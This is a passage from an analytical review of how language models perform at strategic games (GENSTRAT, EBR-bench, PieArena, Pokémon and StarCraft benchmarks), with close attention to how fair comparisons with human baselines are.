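They also scored 66,306 tournament decisions by how many chips each would give up if the rest of the deal were played at equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra gave up no chips in 99.1% of its decisions. The leading models as a group did so 98% of the time on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest, while the weakest fell from 89% to 69%. But most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third.

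A strategy can break even against an equilibrium player and still be exploitable, as with always calling with the Queen in Kuhn poker. The researchers therefore chose positions where an equilibrium player would vary its play, and repeated the same prompt ten times to test whether models vary theirs in the same way.

None of the models randomised properly. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these positions. An opponent who knew these habits could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, 0.06 from the leading models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. These estimates assume that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so its full exploitability could be higher.

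### Whether the ranking carries over to other games

The strongest evidence for a general ability comes from games outside the original 50. The researchers generated ten more games and predicted each model's strength before running any matches. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On ten generated card games without betting, the models' results had a correlation of 0.83 with the original leaderboard.

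They then built six games of other kinds, including two in which the players' interests partly overlap, and had ten of the models play them. The table shows the correlation between the models' ranking in each game and their ranking on the leaderboard.

| Game | What it involves | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Secret objectives, stealing cards and accusations | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | Timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
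| Bargaining | Negotiating a contract with four issues | 0.82 |
| Board game | Moving on a partly hidden map with secret goals | 0.79 |
| Market | Competing to sell products over repeated rounds | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | Drafting cards from a shared market | 0.66 |

For the six games combined, the correlation was 0.95. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) scores had a weaker correlation with the same results, at 0.72. When the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, the GENSTRAT leaderboard still had a correlation of 0.90 with the new results, so it seems to measure something more specific than general quality. But with only ten models, the true figure could be as low as 0.34.

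The wide gap between the strongest and weakest models accounts for much of these correlations. Individual models still ranked differently from game to game. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. In the negotiation, models with high ratings earned more for themselves, but the ranking was less predictive of how much value the two players created together (0.54).

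All these games also run on the same engine, and models have to follow its rulebooks (about 8,600 to 39,000 characters each in the original 50 games), so some of the ability that carries over could be careful reading. Llama did worse in games with a large state space, but more than half of this weakness disappeared when the researchers adjusted for rulebook length.

Some rulebooks left out details or had mistakes, though both players always read the same text. The researchers replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, and no model moved to a different group.

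Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the results. The leading models' advantage was larger in games less like Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and this pattern disappeared after the researchers controlled for the five axes. If the models had relied mainly on what they had read about poker, their advantage should have been largest in the games most like it.

### More reasoning and a known opponent

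Shadarevian and colleagues also tested whether a larger reasoning budget improves play. They ran four models at low and high effort on the same deals against the same opponents:

| Model | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
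| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

All four models did better with more reasoning, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it comes from just three games. More reasoning therefore probably helps, but how much is very uncertain.

In the other experiment, three models wrote complete strategies as programs for 20 games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the strategy printed in the prompt. On the same deals, models did 0.72 chips per game better when they saw the strategy, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

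On five solved games, the researchers could measure how close each model came to the best possible response, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without a description of the strategy and 1.02 with one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01. Scores just above 1 come from luck in the sample. Llama scored 0.53 either way. The two stronger models could therefore exploit a strategy once they had a description of it.

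Nobody tested whether the models could discover an opponent's habits for themselves. A good poker player notices over many hands that an opponent never bluffs, and starts folding more often. GENSTRAT gives models almost no chance to do this, because every match in the main tournament is a single deal against an anonymous opponent, and the models remember nothing afterwards.

Players may also gain little from adapting to a particular opponent in these games. In the simulations, the researchers calculated how much a player gained by choosing the best action against a particular opponent instead of the best action against the whole group. The gain was at most 5% of the typical variation in payoffs in every game. The simulated opponents used simple random strategies, so players might gain more from studying real opponents with stronger habits.

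### Familiar games with changed rules

A model that does well at an entirely new game cannot be repeating a memorised solution. A memorised solution can also mislead a model when a familiar game has changed rules. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered versions of rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma.

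In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Paper beating Rock is worth three points instead of one. Equal probabilities are then no longer the right strategy, because an opponent who always plays Paper would win an average of (3 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 2/3 of a point per round. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors, all three actions must earn zero on average at equilibrium:

- Rock earns *s* − 3*p* = 0
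- Paper earns 3*r* − *s* = 0
- Scissors earns *p* − *r* = 0

The solution is to play Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each. A model that keeps choosing all three equally often is probably repeating the familiar answer. Another version reverses the labels, so that Scissors beats Rock and Rock beats Paper. A third changes both the labels and the payoffs.

The researchers modified the prisoner's dilemma using elements of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each safely catch a hare alone. One version uses the stag hunt's payoffs, which reward coordination. Another keeps the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and only renames the actions "stag" and "hare". A model that bases its choices on the payoffs should play this version the same way as the original.

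Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble responding to changed incentives and transferring knowledge to the altered games. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all considerably older than the leading models in GENSTRAT. The two studies also test different skills, so a model could do well in GENSTRAT's unfamiliar games and still play altered rock-paper-scissors as if it were the standard game. Nobody has yet given the same models both tests.

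These games lasted many rounds, unlike most GENSTRAT matches, so models could learn about their opponents. A model playing 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that always defects could score at most 32 points. Most models scored about 30, while Mistral Large scored between 18.6 and 29.8 depending on the prompt.

The researchers measured how quickly a model understood its opponent by finding the round after which it did at least as well as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Most models met this standard early against the simple programs. But a model that always defects would meet it from the first round without responding to its opponent's moves, so meeting it early does not show that a model has adapted.

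## What makes a comparison between models and people fair

Ratings among models show which model plays best, but not whether any model plays better than a person. To find that out, testers need a human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task. Testers can raise or lower this baseline by changing who plays, how long they have, or whether they may take notes.

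*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between a person and a game program can be unequal. The two sides may differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take, their experience of the game, the expert knowledge they start with and their computing power. People also get tired and nervous, and they have common sense that a program may lack, such as knowing that dragons are usually dangerous. The paper concludes that only a machine essentially equivalent to a human could compete with people on completely fair terms. Testers therefore have to choose which differences to remove, and the right choice depends on what they want to know.

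### Equal conditions and best conditions

A test under equal conditions gives people and models the same instructions, information, time and tools, and shows which side chooses better. A test under best conditions gives each side whatever helps it most, and shows which would do better in practice. A company deciding whether a person or a model should negotiate its contracts needs a test under best conditions, because the person would have a spreadsheet and time to prepare, and the model would have its usual tools.

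The same rules can be harder on one side than the other. A ban on notes matters little to a chess player, who remembers the last few moves, but it badly handicaps a model that retains nothing between calls. A worse problem arises when only one side gets its best conditions. If a model with a carefully built poker scaffold beats volunteers who had ten minutes to learn the game, the result doesn't show which side plays better under equal conditions or which plays better when both have their best conditions.

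*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. It would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though it acknowledges that this is like calling a person more intelligent for picking up a calculator. Giving people the same tools removes the unfair advantage, but it can change what the test measures. If both sides can consult a poker solver, the match is weak evidence of how well either of them plays poker.

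According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, people need elicitation too. Too little time, missing tools or weak rewards can lower a human score, just as a poor prompt can lower a model's. In a risk assessment, a low human baseline makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Under the standard, testers report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them;
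- the scores, with error margins, and any differences between the human test and the model's;
- how much time people had and how much they used;
- what resources they had and what rewarded them for doing well.

None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology, so the same list would work for games.

Neither kind of test shows how well a person and a model would do together. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure such teams much more often and keep solo tests as a first check that takes few resources.

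### Which side a mismatch favours

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who the people are | Beginners represent people in general | Models |
| Number of people | The best of many people faces a model's average run | People |
| Prior experience | Models have read about a famous game that the people have never played | Models |
| Instructions | Only the models' prompt contains useful advice | Models |
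| Practice | People remember earlier games, while models start afresh | People |
| Time | People have a few minutes, while models can reason at great length | Models |
| Incentives | People earn the same however well they play | Models |
| Interface | People play from text laid out for a model | Models |
| Notes and tools | Only the models can run code | Models |
| Habits | A scaffold makes models check for threats, but the people have not learned to | Models |

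Any of these can also favour people rather than models, as comparing a model only with professionals does. But testers usually design a test for models and adapt it for people afterwards, so they may easily overlook what holds people back.

### Who plays for the human side

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting what share of the sample each system outperforms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* instead treats experts as the most useful comparison in its field, because they set the standard for high competence.

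Whether to compare models with experts or with a representative sample of people depends on the game. Most adults have never played Diplomacy, so a model could beat a representative sample without playing well. Experts are a more informative comparison for Diplomacy, as they were for poker when the program Pluribus played professionals. A representative sample makes more sense for newly generated games, which have no experts.

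A small sample of people can't show that a model is better than nearly everyone. A model that is better than only 74% of the population would outscore all of ten randomly chosen people about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the same standard, a model would have to outscore all of 299 randomly chosen people to show that it is better than 99% of the population.

A test by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the problem. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. It is not a multi-player test, since the player chooses one move and no opponent replies. Five chess players each tried 20 positions:

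| Chess rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

The scores follow the ratings only loosely. The player rated 2035 tied with the one rated 2400 and finished 25 percentage points ahead of the one rated 2265. With so few puzzles, this could easily be luck, since 15 correct answers out of 20 would fit a true success rate from about 53% to 89%. A model that solved 60% would score above the players' average of 57% but below the best two, so a reader could call it either better or worse than humans.

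The players' puzzles were also harder than the full set, and models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. Comparing the players' scores with models' scores on all 100 puzzles would therefore favour the models. A model can also write up to a million tokens per puzzle, while Epoch AI notes that its human scores describe people who spend only minutes on each.

Older language tests had similar faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which models had overtaken the human scores. On one task, people were tested on only 3% of the questions given to the models. Many of the human scores also came from a majority vote among several people, which can be more accurate than a typical person. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of answering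 correctly, their majority will be right 94% of the time.

### ARC-AGI-3's human players

The ARC Prize Foundation tested many more people for ARC-AGI-3, although those games are also single-player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the general public who attended 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They varied in age, education and income, but the foundation did not try to recruit a sample that matched the wider population, which Burnell and colleagues recommend doing. Players had one attempt at each game, received the same information as the models and heard no mention of AI testing.

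The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people solved each one. But on the 25 public games, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The foundation revised or removed games that people found too difficult, which favours people in any comparison with models.

The results also help interpret an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6, in which a scaffold worked on the game TR87 but not on BP35. Six of 12 people solved TR87, while only 2 of 14 solved BP35. BP35 seems to be harder for people too, so Opus's failure there is weaker evidence that scaffolds don't carry over to new games.

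Testers also have to turn many players' results into one baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player so that one lucky run could not set the standard. If the second-best player needs 30 actions and the median player needs 45, a model that takes 45 actions would score (30/45)² = 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one. When ARC Prize made this change and raised the cap on each level's score, scores rose by only about half a percentage point. The choice of baseline matters more now that models finish most levels. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra solved levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, but a model can beat the median without beating the best players.

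Players received about $130 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. The session's time limit gave them a reason to hurry, but they earned nothing extra for using fewer actions. The benchmark scores efficiency, so people might have set a tougher baseline if their pay had depended on it.

### Instructions and rewards

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) shows how a small difference in instructions can complicate a result. In this study, 480 people chose between roads, half in all-human groups and half in groups that included AI players. The AI agents' prompt told them to anticipate how others would react, but the people's instructions did not. A player who expects everyone else to take the less-crowded road has a good reason to avoid it, so the extra instruction could explain some of the difference in their choices, even if people and models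 reason equally well.

The players also had little money at stake. They received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their average travel time over 40 rounds. Cutting that average by ten minutes earned a player an extra 25 pence.

*M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on games that mix cooperation and competition, used 50 crowd workers as its human baseline. Each person completed all 24 tasks, which took 10 to 12 hours over several days, and earned an hourly rate regardless of results. Some may not have tried very hard. Fixed pay can also change what people try to do, because they lose no money by being generous to another player. A model that outscores these workers may not be a better strategist than someone playing for money.

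Low stakes matter less when researchers want to know how people usually behave. *General Social Agents* (2025) analysed the choices of 4,249 people, each playing one of 1,490 new games, to test how well AI agents could predict human behaviour. Only 1% of participants received a bonus, which paid a dollar per point, so a point was worth one cent on average. About three people played each game. That is too few for a baseline on any single game, but the whole set can still show how accurate the predictions are overall.

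### Interfaces, notes and habits

In fast video games, a program can have a large advantage in what it sees and how precisely it acts. Canaan and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, beat two professional StarCraft II players in private matches. It could view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera around. After its developers made it control a camera too, it lost a live match to one of those professionals. One loss doesn't prove that the camera was the cause, but the program clearly had an advantage unrelated to strategy in the private matches.

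Language models mostly play slower games through text, so reaction speed rarely matters, but the way the position is presented still does. A model may easily read a chess position encoded as a line of text that a person would struggle to picture, yet misread a board that the person understands at a glance. Testers who want to compare strategy can give each side the same facts in the format it reads best.

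Notes and tools are harder to equalise because people do much of the same work in their heads. A good chess player checks for threats before every move and remembers plans from earlier in the game. A scaffold can make a model do the same with a written checklist and a memory file. Canaan and colleagues point out that people treat better knowledge and deeper calculation as skill in a human player but often as an unfair advantage in a machine.

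Some philosophers argue that a notebook can be as much a part of someone's thinking as their memory. Taken to the extreme, this argument would count a person who only relays a chess engine's moves as the player, so we can't use it to decide which aids to allow.

A practical rule is to count as skill whatever players bring or create for themselves, and to equalise whatever the testers supply. Skill would then include a person's habits, a model's trained ways of reasoning, and any notes either one writes during the game. If the testers give a model a checklist, a strategy guide or a move checker, they should offer people the same help. This rule suits tests under equal conditions. In a test under best conditions, the model can keep its scaffold, but people should also have their coaches, books and preparation.

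### Practice in Earthborne Rangers

People usually improve at a game as they play, so a comparison after one game can give a different result from a comparison after ten. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this with an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness using a deck of cards. Epoch scores it as a single-player game, so the benchmark measures learning and planning, not strategy against opponents.

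Each model plays the game's opening segment ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning. The score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the model completes in the better of the last two. The model has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a folder for notes. The software compacts the model's conversation several times in each playthrough, so the model needs good notes to retain specific lessons.

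Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. One problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight. The models also tried few types of deck, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

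At that stage, the human comparison came from one experienced player, who recalled completing 20 of the 21 objectives in a recent playthrough. This showed that a person could play far better than the models, but not how quickly people learn the game.

Epoch AI then ran a human study in July and August. The 15 participants came from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and had varying experience of the game. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for completing at least 10 objectives and 50% for at least 15. They had ten playthroughs and used the same game engine as the models, through a text interface with coloured keywords and boxes to make it easier to read.

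Epoch matched the conditions for people and models carefully, but some differences remain. People could stop early if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would count, so they could wait until they felt ready. Epoch excluded two people who dropped out, which raised the human average if they left because they were doing badly. People recruited through a research group's contacts may also be better at complicated games than most adults.

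Models' memory settings also affected the comparison. In August, Epoch found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software compacted its conversation earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. For a time, Epoch ran every model both ways and reported the better result. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, argued that the setup still put models at a disadvantage and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models organise their notes without being told to, and it similarly lets people manage their own.

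GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark is meant to test. Epoch banned the card in September and replaced Astra's published score with one from a run without it.

The ban makes the benchmark a better test of broad skill at the game, but it makes the comparison with people less equal. The human study ended before the ban, so the people on the chart could use a card that newer models can't, and the best player did use it. Epoch checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card, but that doesn't show how the best human player would have done.

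The best recent models do improve with practice, so July's finding no longer holds for them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one of Epoch's settings, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for Opus 5.5, perhaps because that gain appeared in only one setting.

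Epoch AI calculates the benefit of practice differently for people and models. For a model, it compares a full run with a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the model knows from the start that both count. For a person, it compares the last two playthroughs with the first two, which the person knew would not count. Although Epoch saw nobody treat the early playthroughs as throwaways, people may still have explored more in them and scored lower as a result. If so, the human gain from practice is smaller than it appears, and the best models are closer to matching it.

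## How models compare with people on the same games

Few researchers have had people and language models play the same strategic game under recorded conditions. The best evidence comes from business negotiation and Pokémon battles. There is the least evidence for the games that made earlier game-playing programs famous.

### Poker, chess, Diplomacy and Werewolf

There seem to be no published matches between people and current general models at poker, chess, Diplomacy or Werewolf that are long enough and well enough documented to compare the two sides.

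Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but it could only play poker. General models have mostly played against one another or other programs. GPT-5.5 lost to GTOWizard while using the PokerSkill framework, but this doesn't show how it compares with human players, because a professional might lose to the same program by a larger or smaller margin.

OpenAI's o3 has an estimated chess rating of 1686 on a human scale, but that estimate comes from matches against other models, so a person with the same rating might not score 50% against o3. A person could also win some games just by playing until o3 ran out of attempts at a legal move.

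Cicero outscored people at Diplomacy in 2022, but a planning engine separate from its language model chose its orders. The general models in the 2025 Diplomacy study played only against another model, and Game Arena's Werewolf matches are also between models. Comparing models with people at Werewolf would be hard, because a person's result depends on their teammates, and the other players might recognise the only person in the game by their writing.

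In the word game Decrypto, a player must hint at secret words so that a teammate understands but an eavesdropping opponent doesn't. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* reports that, in experiments that mixed people and models, language models did worse than people on key measures of play. They also did worse than simple programs that compare words by meaning. Those programs don't reason about what other players are thinking, so the models' trouble may have been partly with choosing and matching hints.

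### Negotiation

PieArena has the most fully described comparison with people. Zhu and colleagues recorded 167 negotiations at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. Two students negotiated with each other in 23 of them, and a student negotiated with GPT-5 in the other 144.

The 23 student pairs did the same job-offer negotiation exercise as the models, each of which negotiated with a copy of itself. The student pairs averaged 0.874 of the largest possible joint surplus. Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, with averages from 0.943 to 0.960. GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 were not significantly different from the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were significantly worse. With the state-tracking and planning modules, GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 moved ahead of the students, and no model did significantly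 worse than them.

That last result excludes negotiations that ended without a verified deal. If those count as zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls far below the students even with the modules. Grok-4's average without the modules falls from 0.943 to 0.85, which would put it slightly behind the students if every student pair reached a deal. Gemini 3 Pro reached a deal all 20 times without the modules, so its lead is unchanged, while GPT-5 drops to 0.91.

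Two copies of a model may also find it easier to agree than two students do, because the copies have the same habits. The job-offer exercise therefore doesn't show how well a model would work with a person. For that, Zhu and colleagues had students negotiate with GPT-5 in two other exercises:

| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Price of a property | Several terms of a job |
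| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's scaffold | None or both modules, at random | Both modules |
| Setting | In class, during the final lecture | Take-home final assignment |
| Extra preparation | None reported | Lesson on trading one term for another |
| Sessions that ended in a deal | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
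| GPT-5's average share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The main analysis uses fewer sessions because the researchers balanced who spoke first across GPT-5's scaffold settings in Main Street and across the student's roles in Hire Talent.

On Main Street, GPT-5 took a significantly larger share than the students both without the modules (*p* = 0.019) and with them (*p* < 0.0001). A direct comparison of the two versions found no significant difference (*p* = 0.21), so the smaller *p* value with the modules does not show that they helped. If you picked one session of each kind at random, GPT-5 would have the larger share in the one with the modules about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With only 34 sessions of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

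A more serious problem is that GPT-5 was always the buyer. In PieArena's other price-haggling exercise, the better role alone was worth about 62% of the surplus. If buyers had a similar advantage on Main Street, GPT-5 could have taken 60% without negotiating any better than the students. Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lead mainly to the model's ability to claim value. To show that, they would have needed to have the students play the buyer in half the sessions.

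Hire Talent did assign roles at random, and the students took slightly more than GPT-5, 53.8% against 46.2%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27). A rough calculation from that *p* value puts the students' true average share between about 47% and 61%. The two sides may have been equal, or the students may have had an advantage as large as GPT-5's on Main Street.

The extra lesson may not be why the students caught up, because Hire Talent also had more terms to trade, random roles and a different setting. Students working at home may have had more time to think, and some could have used tools of their own. GPT-5 had the modules in every session, so the results don't show how it would have done against these students without the modules.

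The share of the surplus also leaves out the size of the surplus and the 7% or 8% of sessions that ended without a deal, both of which would matter to a company choosing a negotiator. A negotiator who takes 46% of a large surplus can earn more than one who takes 60% of a small one.

The students' incentives to take part included course credit, individual feedback and a cash lottery. If their chances in the lottery didn't depend on the deal, they lost no money by making a poor one. But they had just finished a semester of negotiation training, which makes them a much stronger baseline than most volunteers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators, though the students in their own study all came from one school.

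GPT-5 ranked first among PieArena's 13 models, so a typical model of the time would probably have done worse against the students. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and Zhu and colleagues tested no other model against people.

### Pokémon battles

In a Pokémon battle, two players each have a team of creatures, and both choose an action at the same time every turn. Each player usually has about nine options, such as attacking or switching to another creature. Chance affects the results, and players learn what their opponent has only as the battle goes on. Thousands of people play every day on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator with a ranked "ladder" that pairs players of similar strength.

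The ladder gives researchers plenty of human opponents, but its results are easy to misread. *PokeLLMon* (2024) describes a scaffolded language model that won 48.57% of 105 ladder battles over two days in January 2024. The scaffold gave the model a record of earlier turns and facts from a Pokémon database. The agent also won 56% of 50 battles against an invited player with more than 15 years of experience, whom the researchers chose to represent average human ability. They described the agent as performing at human parity.

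*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that winning about half of one's ladder games is weak evidence of human-level play. The ladder tries to match players with opponents at their own level, so almost anyone who isn't far below the human range will win about half the time, whether they are mediocre or excellent. The 50 battles against the invited player avoid this problem, but they involve only one person, and 28 wins are consistent with a true win rate from about 42% to 69%.

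Pokémon Showdown has a better measure than ladder win rate called GXE, which estimates a player's chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the whole pool. An excellent player would have a much higher GXE than a mediocre one, even if both win half their ladder games.

*PokéChamp* (2025) gives a ladder rating instead of a win rate. Its scaffold adds a minimax search, which looks a few turns ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. The prompts also include the calculated damage of each move. The agent's projected rating was 1300 to 1500, between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. This range is wide, because if ladder ratings work like standard Elo ratings, a player rated 1500 would beat one rated 1300 about three times in four.

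Much of PokéChamp's strength came from the scaffold. Running on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, PokéChamp won 64% of its battles against the earlier PokéLLMon agent, which ran on the much larger GPT-4o. A human-level result for the whole system is therefore weak evidence of how well the language model would battle by itself.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison, covering language models, specialist programs and people. They also ran a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference that drew more than 100 teams across two tracks. The language models they tested, which included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, all played inside an extended version of PokéChamp's scaffold, so there are no results for models without a scaffold. The specialists are neural networks trained only to battle, using more than 4 million reconstructions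 of human play and 18 million battles between programs. The largest has 200 million parameters, a fortieth as many as the small Llama model.

In the competition, specialist networks and search programs dominated the entries built on language models. On the human ladder, the strongest of the researchers' own agents were competitive with top players but not superhuman. Karten and colleagues describe considerable gaps between language models, specialists and the best people, with language models last. They also find that skill at Pokémon battles is almost unrelated to scores on 49 standard language-model benchmarks, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it would play against a person.

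The time limit makes the language models' position harder to judge. Players on the ladder normally have 60 to 90 seconds per turn, which Karten and colleagues found was not enough for language models. They therefore offer a version with almost unlimited time, but it runs on a separate server for AI agents, which they set up to avoid disturbing human players. As a result, the models have enough time only in games without human opponents.

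The players also differ in experience. The specialists learned from millions of battles, and top human players have practised for years. The language models had read a great deal about Pokémon, including lists of the best creatures, but their developers did not train them to battle. The gap shows that reading was a poor substitute for practice, but we can't tell from it how good a language model could become after practising as much as the people had. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra by several months.

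*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a newer specialist for Pokémon's official tournament format and reports 681 ladder games against people who didn't know they were playing a program. This makes the results more realistic, because people played as they normally do, but they never agreed to take part. The developers plan to withhold the trained versions of their program because strong bots could flood the public ladder. Showdown's staff had already put technical limits on ladder bots in April 2026, so future comparisons with people may have to rely on volunteers.

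### Games that don't wait for the players

In a real-time game, a player who chooses well but slowly can still lose, so results depend on speed as well as strategy, and often on aim and precise control.

In KradleBench, a set of Minecraft tests from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall and one expert human came second, but the human was far ahead in combat. Fighting in Minecraft depends on aiming and timing as well as deciding when to attack, so Astra's poor combat results could reflect weak control of the character more than weak strategy. The overall ranking depends on how much weight combat has, and another expert might have finished above Astra or further below it.

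StarCraft gives a better idea of how much speed matters. Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had models play StarCraft: Brood War directly, in real time, through coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. Older models tended to treat it as a turn-based game, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still thinking. Newer models did this less often. The table shows the results for seven of the systems, all from OpenAI, each of which played 18 games against other models:

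| Model | Reasoning effort | Actions per minute | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Low | 25.7 | 14–4 |
| Astra | Medium | 17.2 | 16–2 |
| Astra | Extra high | 12.6 | 18–0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 18.1 | 12–6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 10.1 | 13–5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 8.0 | 11–7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 23.8 | 9–9 |

Speed clearly wasn't the main reason some models won more games than others. Luna acted almost twice as often as Astra at its highest setting but won half as many games. Astra won every game while taking only about one action every five seconds. Differences between settings of the same model could be luck.

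Speed may still separate the models from people. A person who can act many times in five seconds can control several groups of units at once, however good or bad their plans are. Swerdlow judges that no model played above beginner level, but this is an informed opinion rather than a result, because he measured no human baseline.

In McPheeters's StarSkirmish tests, bots written by GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of their games against the best human-written bots. Slow reactions can't explain this result, because a finished bot reacts at once.

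Karten and colleagues report a timed comparison as well, in a single-player game that tests planning and navigation but not strategy against an opponent. The task is to reach and defeat the first major opponent in Pokémon Emerald, which the computer controls. These were the times:

| Player | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, scaffolded | about 2:24 on average |
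| Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaffolded | 6:25 to 20:45 |

The scaffold found routes across the map, kept a plan, and used separate agents for battles and puzzles. Without a sophisticated scaffold, no leading model in the competition made meaningful progress. The human players needed no such help, but comparing finishing times may overstate how much better they planned. Gemini 3 Flash finished fastest among the models but used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro, so a slower model can play more efficiently. The number of actions would be a fairer measure of planning than time, though time better predicts who would win a race.

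### Unfamiliar board games

A small experiment from 2025 compared people with four OpenAI models on three familiar games (chess, Go on a small board and four in a row) and three new ones that nobody could have studied (Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses). The organiser designed the new games to be about as complex as the familiar ones. Five of the organiser's friends and relatives took turns as the human player. The human player, the models and a player that chose moves at random played 90 games in six tournaments.

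Each player met every other player once per tournament, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The maximum in each game was therefore 5:

| Game | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fantastical Chess (new) | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Go, 9-by-9 board | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shove (new) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Four in a row | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
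| Total | 23.5 | 27 | 14 | 8 |

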